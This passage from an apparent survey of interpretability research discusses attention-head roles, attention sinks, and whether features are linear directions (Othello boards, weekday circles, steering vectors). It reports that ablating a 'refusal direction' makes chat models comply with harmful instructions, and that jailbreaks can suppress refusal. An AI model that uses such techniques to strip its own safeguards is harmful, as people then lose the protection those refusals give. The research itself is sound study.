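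In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore mostly about the definition of in-context learning, and the older result does not transfer to the few-shot tasks that many people associate with the term.

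The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads only for their attention patterns on random tokens. The researchers tested both on separate tasks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Still, the selection method alone would not obviously explain why the gap widens as models grow.

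A head can also change its role during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and then lost much of their induction score. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suspect that induction is a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction score falls only because their attention is now divided. But they point out that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did considerable damage, which is evidence against this explanation.

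### Attention sinks

Unlike a database lookup, a softmax head cannot return nothing when no entry matches, because its weights always add up to one. When the matches are poor, many heads attend to the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call a position that attracts attention in this way an attention sink.

Barbero and colleagues found that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong attention sinks. They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the sequence. The marker had the shortest value vector of those they compared and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

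An attention head multiplies each position's value vector by its attention weight, so the amount of information it moves depends on both. A weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The second position contributes over five times as much, even though a plot of the attention weights would make the first look far more important.

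Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require this arrangement. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model spreads some of its attention over ordinary tokens when it should output zero, its value-output circuit must turn those tokens into almost nothing. The model has only one such circuit, so when the trigger arrives, it has lost the information it needs for the average. Any one-layer model that does the task almost perfectly must therefore put almost all its attention on the beginning marker when it should output zero.

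For models with several layers, the theorem requires only that at least one layer have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one. The task is artificial, but it closely resembles what the apostrophe head does.

Repeated averaging across many layers can make the vectors at different positions too similar, and Barbero and colleagues propose that a head that does nothing also helps by slowing this down. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change affected other positions much more if they had first removed the beginning marker. This fits their account, but removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which may have its own effects.

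*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) tests what happens when a head in Mistral-7B, an older open model, cannot use its sink. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the most recent 64 tokens did more damage than deleting the head. The sink therefore appears to prevent the head from adding noise.

Attention to a sink does not always mean that a head is inactive, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, describe a second kind that broadcasts one vector to many positions. The two kinds look the same in an attention map, but one can distinguish them from the value vectors. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The sink's own value can then have length at most

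(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, this comes to about 0.11, so a sink whose value vector has ordinary length must be adding something to the head's output.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values under a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had values of ordinary length and sent nearly the same vector to every position. Setting a sink's value to zero had little effect for the first kind but changed the model's representations for the second. Models that handle both images and text may also contain informative sinks. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions recent work in which the sink carried global information that influenced the output.

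Whether sinks appear also depends on the architecture. Ran-Milo notes that they are absent from models with gated attention, in which a head can reduce its output directly. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the inactive sinks they could detect but increased the broadcasting ones. Developers can also add a learned score to each softmax that absorbs weight without corresponding to any token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this score became the main sink in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design omits the score.

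### A head with one main role

Researchers usually name a head after one job, such as "induction head". The most thorough test of such a label concerns head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that this head has one main role across the whole range of GPT-2's training text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 looks up the earlier "love" by attending to it, then lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

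Tests of both circuits support the account. The researchers computed what the head would write after attending to each token in the vocabulary, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also paired each possible prediction with each possible earlier token. For 95.7% of predictions, the head's attention score was highest for the matching token.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the rest with averages. They then calculated

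effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_removed

where D_removed is the average change in the model's predictions when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its average, and D_restricted is the change when only copy suppression remains. If the first is 1 and the second 0.231, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the effect, which is the figure they report. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

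The calculation keeps the head's real attention weights, so it shows what happens if the head can only suppress copies, at the strength it already uses. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict exactly when or how strongly it will do so. The remaining 23.1% might reflect a second role or an imprecise description of the first. Even so, few functional stories about language models include a measurement of how much behaviour they explain over such varied text. The role also complicates ablations of other heads, because removing a head that copies a name leaves copy suppression with less to suppress. This effect accounted for 39% of the compensation in one name-completion task.

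### Heads with several roles

Successor heads are a similarly neat discovery, but the result on ordinary text is less tidy. These heads look up a token and return a transformed version of it, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A head qualifies if its value-output circuit favours the correct successor over every other member of the same sequence for more than half of the tokens tested.

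The researchers then studied the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text. They sorted the places where the head improved the prediction by what it seemed to be doing. Incrementing accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement, and 28.7% fitted none of their categories. The remaining third came from copying earlier tokens, favouring later items in a sequence without picking the immediate successor, and completing acronyms, such as helping to predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

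The test on the weights was accurate, but it covered only numbers, days, months and letters, so it could not have revealed the head's acronym behaviour. The label "successor head" misdescribes most of this head's measured benefit. Gould and colleagues still consider the head interpretable because several of its behaviours make sense individually.

Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small to estimate how many have more than one job. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer, then found the ten learned features that depended most on each head. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features. The other 130, about 90%, appeared to have at least two jobs.

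The researchers checked head 10.2, one of the 130, without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it repeats digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of certain web links. Of the 12 heads in that layer, ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks, which have no obvious connection.

The 90% figure is an estimate from human judgement and could be wrong in either direction. A small sample of features may hide a common pattern, so that a head with one job seems to have several. Other jobs may be missed because they don't appear among the top ten features. The count also depends on how broadly one defines a job. Head 10.7 suppresses "love" in one text and "Beijing" in another, and this counts as one role only because McDougall and colleagues found a rule that covers both. A safer claim is that most heads in this small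 model are hard to describe with a single label, at the level of description a person reaches by reading examples.

Oskin has since measured what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend to in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin sorted the attention into twelve operations by its target, such as the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the start of a sentence, or content words at least 65 tokens back. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, defined broadly enough to include line breaks and the first 64 tokens of a passage. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the remaining attention. By Oskin's criteria, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

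These categories describe where a head attends rather than what it does. A head that always found the subject of the current verb would have one role, but Oskin's count would spread it over several distances because subjects can be near or far. The result also depends on how one draws the categories. After Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers. The low median is strong evidence against labelling heads by simple attention patterns, but weaker evidence that each head has several unrelated jobs.

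### Heads that change with the text

A label could still be useful if a head did its named job whenever the job arose. We can test this with retrieval heads, which copy a relevant detail from somewhere in a long text. Researchers have usually identified them by averaging over many texts and keeping the heads that copy most often. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead examined each generated token. They hid a short passage in a long document and asked the model to retrieve it. They counted a head as active if the token it attended to most strongly was in the hidden passage and was also the token the model generated next.

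In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Overlap between consecutive steps was measured as the number of heads active at both divided by the number active at either. It was only 0.28, so two steps with 13 active heads each would share five or six. Across the five models tested, overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.51.

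In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads active at each step nearly eliminated retrieval, while disabling the same average number from the usual fixed list did much less damage. Lin and colleagues conclude that the fixed list cannot replace the heads active at each step. But the comparison is biased because they selected the active heads after seeing which ones attended to the right token, so removing them should do more harm than removing heads chosen in advance. Their definition also exaggerates how much the set of active heads changes between steps, since a head stops counting as active if the right token slips from first to second place in its attention.

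A separate experiment suggests that the retrieval heads on the fixed list provide only limited backup. As Lin and colleagues disabled more of the active heads, some heads on the list began to attend to the right token, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had disabled 20. So a monitor that tracked only the listed heads could miss much of what the model retrieves at a particular step.

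Some copying heads are more stable over large amounts of text. Oskin selected the 16 heads in Mistral-7B that best predicted the next word by copying from an earlier occurrence of the current one. When Oskin repeated the selection on a different half of the novels, 13 of the 16 were the same. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues, because a head can be among the best on average but still inactive at many steps.

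"Finds relevant information" would also be too generous a description of these lookups in long texts, because their success depends on what they match on. In Oskin's tests, models could find a distant passage that shared a rare word with the question. If the question only described the thing it asked about, the models succeeded 95% of the time when the passage was nearby but at most 16% of the time when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens away. Even a model with 70 billion parameters had this problem.

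### Checking a label against the head's ordinary behaviour

Some labels fail because a head can pass the test for a role by doing something else. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, searched GPT-2 Small for heads that detect whether the current word has already appeared. In four heads, a repeated word sent between 51 and 146 times as much attention to its earlier occurrence as a new word sent to a random earlier position. This seemed decisive because the next most selective head in the model had a ratio of only 2.7.

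Balogh proposed that these heads work like Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items belong to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has stored, but it gives more false alarms as it fills up. False alarms from head 3.0 followed the theoretical curve closely as the number of different words in the text increased, but the texts had also become longer. When Balogh fixed every text at 200 tokens and varied only the number of different words, the head gave false alarms 100% of the time, even with five words, and so did ordinary heads chosen for comparison. Head 3.0 attended to earlier text in general, and the fitted curve had tracked the length of the text.

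Two of the other heads passed this control, with false alarms on at most 4% of new words even when the text contained 180 different words. The remaining head, 1.11, gave false alarms on 62.7% of new words when the text contained five words and on all of them when it contained 50. Balogh considers this the classic Bloom-filter curve, but five data points are weak evidence for any particular curve, and the head would be a poor detector in most texts. Ablating the heads affected predictions after new words as well as repeated ones, so even the best candidates appear to do more than detect repetition.

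A general baseline can help separate a head's response to a particular text from its usual behavior. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated one in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For each pair of vocabulary tokens, such as "October" and "was", they averaged how much a head attends from one to the other over a large collection of text. These averages predict the head's output, and the difference between the predicted and real output is the head's mean-field deviation. The deviation arises either because the head attends to unusual positions or because the positions it attends to contain information that their tokens do not usually carry.

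Early in training, the deviation hardly matters. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, Adler and colleagues could replace the attention heads with their averages with almost no loss in predictive performance, at least for frequent tokens. A fixed table of token pairs describes attention well at this stage, without any search through the particular text. The averages stopped being adequate around the time induction heads appeared.

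In trained models, ranking heads by deviation put many known in-context learning heads near the top, along with heads that track position or content. Function-vector heads chosen by this ranking worked about as well as those chosen by patching, although the ranking requires only one run through the text.

A large deviation means that a head's output depends heavily on the particular text, but it doesn't show which rule the head follows, since induction and function-vector heads can both have large deviations while doing different things. A small deviation may be more useful for testing a label, because a table of the head's average behaviour already predicts most of its output. Any more elaborate explanation of such a head should predict something that the table does not.

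## Features as directions in activation space

The third functional story, the linear representation hypothesis, is about what the vectors in the residual stream stand for.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as an equation. For any input, the activation is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here aᵢ is the fixed direction for feature i, and the nonnegative number zᵢ measures how strongly the input has that feature. The number of features M can be far larger than the number of entries in x, which is called superposition. With so many directions, some weighted sum could produce almost any vector, so the hypothesis also requires that only a few of the zᵢ be nonzero on any one input.

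Suppose the unit vectors a₁ and a₂ represent French and legal language, and a French contract produces the activation 3a₁ + 2a₂. The dot product of this activation with a₁ is 3 if the two directions are perpendicular, but 3.2 if their cosine is 0.1, because legal language then contributes 0.2. Adding a₁ to the activation raises the strength of French from 3 to 4 and leaves legal language at 2. So if activations are weighted sums of feature directions, a linear probe can read a feature and a steering vector can change it.

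### Versions of the hypothesis

People use the same name for several claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every feature is a direction | One feature that the network represents in another way |
| A linear probe can read this feature here | Even the best linear probe makes too many errors |
| The model uses this direction | Changing the activation along it does not change the output as the feature implies |
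| One dimension is enough for this feature | The feature needs a plane or a larger space that does not split into separate features |

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) addresses the last claim. It replaces each term zᵢaᵢ in the sum with Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ maps that list into activation space. Under this definition alone, any two ordinary features would count as one two-dimensional feature, so the paper also requires that no rotation can split a feature into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split because they can vary independently, and dog breeds would split because each breed could have its own direction, with only one active at a time.

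### Mine and yours in Othello

The Othello model, mentioned earlier as a case where the choice of feature mattered, first seemed to be evidence against the hypothesis. It predicts legal moves from a list of earlier ones, and its training data never mention a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the model's activations but that linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tried the labels "mine" and "yours". (They give the model eight layers, not the seven in Lee and colleagues' survey.)

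| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained copy of the model never got above 37%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even in a single-layer version.

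The gap arises because a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a piece is mine, meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is yours. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A piece is black exactly when m × t = 1. With m and t as coordinates, the black pieces lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates those pairs, so a linear probe fails, while a nonlinear one can multiply m and t. Slightly under half the squares are empty over an average game, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every piece would score about 73%, close to the linear probe's 75%.

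Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they altered one square by adding its "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Against those moves, the intervention reduced the model's errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, about as low as the 0.12 from an earlier, more complicated method based on nonlinear probes.

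The board directions explain only part of how the model finds its moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model probably uses both the board and a second, simpler way to find legal moves.

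Othello is also an unusually easy case. The rules determine the correct label for every square, and someone who knows the rules can think of labelling squares "mine" and "yours". When a linear probe for honesty fails, it is much harder to tell whether the model represents honesty nonlinearly or the researcher has labelled the wrong feature.

### One refusal direction or several

Much of the evidence for feature directions in large language models comes from steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held it at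 ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction influences the output, although no ordinary text would produce an activation that strong.

Refusal is a more practical example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token position made them refuse far fewer, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

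Later work supports the second half of that conclusion more strongly than the claim that there is a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of the follow-ups. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every sum αv₁ + βv₂ + … with no negative coefficients, so it includes infinitely many directions between its edges. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

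*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, declining a task the model cannot do, and asking for missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

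Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human.

A shared component would explain both results. Suppose each refusal direction is an equal mixture of a common part c and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. Any two such directions have a cosine of 0.5. Steering one unit along either of them adds 0.71 units of c, so they work equally well if c is what triggers refusal. But if an activation of length 1 lies along one direction, removing the other only shortens it to 0.87. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few, which fits this explanation. But part of the overlap between directions may come from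 the method, because most of them were computed as differences from the same set of harmless prompts.

"Refusal is a direction" therefore fairly describes how to make these models refuse more often, but it leaves out much of how they represent the reasons for refusing.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues found the standard counterexample to the claim that one dimension is enough. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, and so do those for the months. If we number the days from Monday = 0, an idealised version of the circle puts day d at

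(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Four of the days are then at these points:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

If "two days later" were a direction, adding one fixed vector would turn any day into the day after next. When the days are evenly spaced around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), the vector that turns Monday into Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Friday should give Sunday, but it gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is far outside the circle and closest in angle to Thursday.

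No single vector can be added to an activation to move every day of the week forward by two days. Seven such moves cover 14 days and return to the same day of the week, so seven copies of the vector would have to add up to zero. This is only possible if the vector itself is zero, in which case adding it doesn't change the day.

A rotation does work. Two days is two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees, and rotating a point (p, q) by that angle gives

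(−0.22p − 0.97q, 0.97p − 0.22q)

For Friday, this comes to (0.62, −0.78), which is Sunday. The same formula turns Monday into Wednesday and Saturday into Monday.

The circle rules out a single line on which some days are further along than others, but it is compatible with other kinds of linearity. A rotation is a linear operation, and a linear probe can identify all seven days, because the dot product with a day's own position is largest for that day. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that each lies within a small flat subspace.

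### Whether the model rotates anything

Having such a circle is not enough for a model to do calendar sums by rotating it. Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

They then moved the activation at the word for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with averages. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as transplanting the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries the information about the starting day, but the experiment does not show how the model adds two days to it.

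*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced that step in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition rather than a rotation of the weekday or month circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 around layer 18, and only later converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered with the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. This figure includes cases where it answered 114, which they attribute to the model ignoring the hundreds for such small sums. The copied activation never produced a month, and sums of 9 and 21 gave different results, although both lead to September.

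The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer's MLP neurons, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They wrote to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than to the weekday or month circle. At the position where the model adds, a probe could not reliably detect the weekday or month circle until layers 22–25, after the sum was complete.

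A researcher who had seen the month circle and knew the model answers month questions well could easily have inferred the wrong algorithm. Their description of the geometry would have been accurate, but patching the activation into a sum would have shown that their explanation of its function was wrong.

### The space between the days

A circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday represent something, perhaps late Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. Adding "very early" to a prompt moved a day's activation slightly toward the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it slightly toward the next.

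Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

A causal test used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the circle's plane, derived from "early" and "late" prompts, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

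In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation toward the centre of the circle, along the radius for one of the two days, so the gaps between days stayed empty. Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. The activations for each day at first looked widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once that shift was removed, the activations formed seven clusters.

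When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They interpret this as seven separate states arranged in a circle. The low sensitivity near each day is weaker evidence than the rest, because researchers do not yet know how reliably such low sensitivity marks the regions of activation space that real text produces. Weekdays are also discrete, so continuous concepts such as colours or temperatures might behave differently.

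### Helices, curves and onions

Lee and colleagues' survey lists several features with other shapes, including the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found for numbers in addition problems. As a number grows, one coordinate rises steadily along a line while each pair of others moves around a circle, so adding 3 is a shift along the line and a rotation on each circle. The one-direction story is partly right here because the steady coordinate behaves like a direction, but a probe that read only that coordinate would miss what the circles contribute.

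Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, also represents some information along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. The model represents this count along a curve that winds through several dimensions, and attention heads twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The final decision about whether the next word fits is linear, because the model arranges its estimates so that a flat boundary separates "break" from "continue". Interventions confirmed the mechanism. The paper also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which it compares to visual illusions. A linear probe for the final decision could work well without revealing the curve behind it.

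The onion code is a more thorough counterexample than the circle. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found it in GRUs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single running vector. In an onion code, an item's position determines how far the activation lies from a centre, so different positions occupy different shells. A linear probe splits the space with a flat boundary, which cannot separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it. Allowing the feature a few more dimensions was enough for the circle, but it isn't enough here. The result counts strongly against the claim that all features in all neural networks are directions, but is only indirect evidence about transformers.

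### When linear structure appears

An explanation of these shapes would help to predict where the direction story holds. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace many of them to which words appear near each other. How often two months appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. From this symmetry, the researchers proved that simple word embeddings, which learn only from such counts, must place month m at

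(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …), where θ = 2πm/12

The first and largest pair of coordinates forms the circle, and later pairs add smaller ripples. Years of history don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. A linear probe can still read the year from this curve by combining the coordinates, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't imply that the feature lies along a line.

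The predictions matched real word embeddings and the internal activations of language models. The circle still appeared when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

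Word embeddings of this kind have the circles even though they do no arithmetic. This makes the finding about Llama's calendar sums less surprising, since a circle can come from the training text without being part of an algorithm.

Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, studied relations such as "the capital of" in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They tested whether one linear formula, W × (subject's activation) + b, could produce the representation of the right answer for every subject. It tended to work when the subjects and answers often appeared together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, and to fail when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can know both kinds of fact well, so ignorance of the rarer facts does not fully explain the difference.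 It is still unknown whether frequency itself causes the linear structure.

According to Lee and colleagues, the main proofs that language models should develop linear representations apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix. But most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and several of the nonlinear shapes appeared in the last layer. The proofs therefore don't justify using a probe at, for example, layer 15 of 32.

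### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Even if a probe reads a feature accurately, it may only do so in the contexts where the researcher trained it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes for factuality on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions with a known answer, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded activations as the model processed "Yes" or "No". They summarised each probe's performance as

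margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that the probe favours true answers, and a negative one means that it favours false ones.

When the conversation established that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of wrong answers, the first version of the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the expected answer, which is usually the true one in ordinary conversations. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data so that the new probe had to tell truth from falsehood regardless of which answer was expected.

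The improved probe also reversed, but more selectively. In one scripted conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it makes increasingly grand claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. After each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about that conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science questions. Gemma had not written either script, but a similar conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results.

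The model's answers had also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings alternated with the side that was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. The direction would then measure what is true *according to the current character*, which matches the facts as long as the character is an ordinary helpful assistant. Science-fiction stories, which the context clearly marked as fiction, had much less effect than conversations.

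The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more prone to it. The study used only a few conversations, most of them dramatic. It also read activations after the answer had appeared, so it cannot show that the model used this direction to choose the answer. In separate experiments, steering with the same vector before the answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

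Lampinen and colleagues kept the probe fixed and tracked how the activations changed. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, instead computed two truth directions for each statement, one with a relevant passage in the prompt and one without, and measured the angle between them. In all four models tested (3 to 12 billion parameters), the two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much closer together in the middle layers, though they never coincided. In some later layers the angle widened again, especially when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

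The large angles in early layers are probably weak evidence about truth, because probes did poorly there and unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Each direction also came from prompts with an instruction to support or refute one statement, so it may mix truth with the instruction. Still, steering along these directions reliably reversed the models' outputs. Context seems to change a truth direction without making it useless, at least in the middle layers.

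### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering vectors often have the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vector for each behaviour was the average difference between the activations for an answer that shows the behaviour and those for an answer that doesn't.

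Two measurements predicted which behaviours were easy to steer. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction. Suppose one behaviour has differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both get the steering vector (1, 0), but its cosine with each difference is 0.98 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second, so it matches neither of the second behaviour's differences well. The other was how well the steering direction separated the activations for the two kinds of answer.

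Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, much like the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared. Changing the type of prompt therefore did not fix unreliable behaviours.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the measurements have other possible explanations. For example, a set of questions labelled as one behaviour may contain several, each with a good direction of its own, and the average would then fit none of them well. Either way, a researcher can check how well the differences agree before relying on the vector, instead of discovering the problem through failed attempts.

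### The reply from local approximation

Defenders of linear methods can accept all these counterexamples and still reply that a direction is a useful approximation, because almost any smooth curve looks straight from close enough. On an idealised weekday circle of radius 1, replacing a 10-degree turn with a straight step misses the correct point by only 0.015. For a turn of one full day, or 51 degrees, the error is 0.39, almost half the distance between neighbouring days.

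The reply is convincing for many purposes. Adding (−1.22, 0.97) moves Monday exactly to Wednesday, which suits someone who needs only that change, even if the same vector fails for Friday. Vector addition edited the Othello board about as well as a more elaborate method, and one vector was enough to make chat models refuse. An engineer who has tested such an intervention on the prompts that matter does not need a theory of the shape of the underlying representation.

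The approximation is less useful where the model has no intermediate states. A small step from Monday toward Tuesday is geometrically accurate, but according to Gupta and colleagues it leads to a region that activations from ordinary text rarely reach, rather than to a slightly later time. Most of the change in behaviour then happens at once. Lee and colleagues add that researchers who assume linearity and never try a nonlinear alternative can't tell how much they lose by assuming it.

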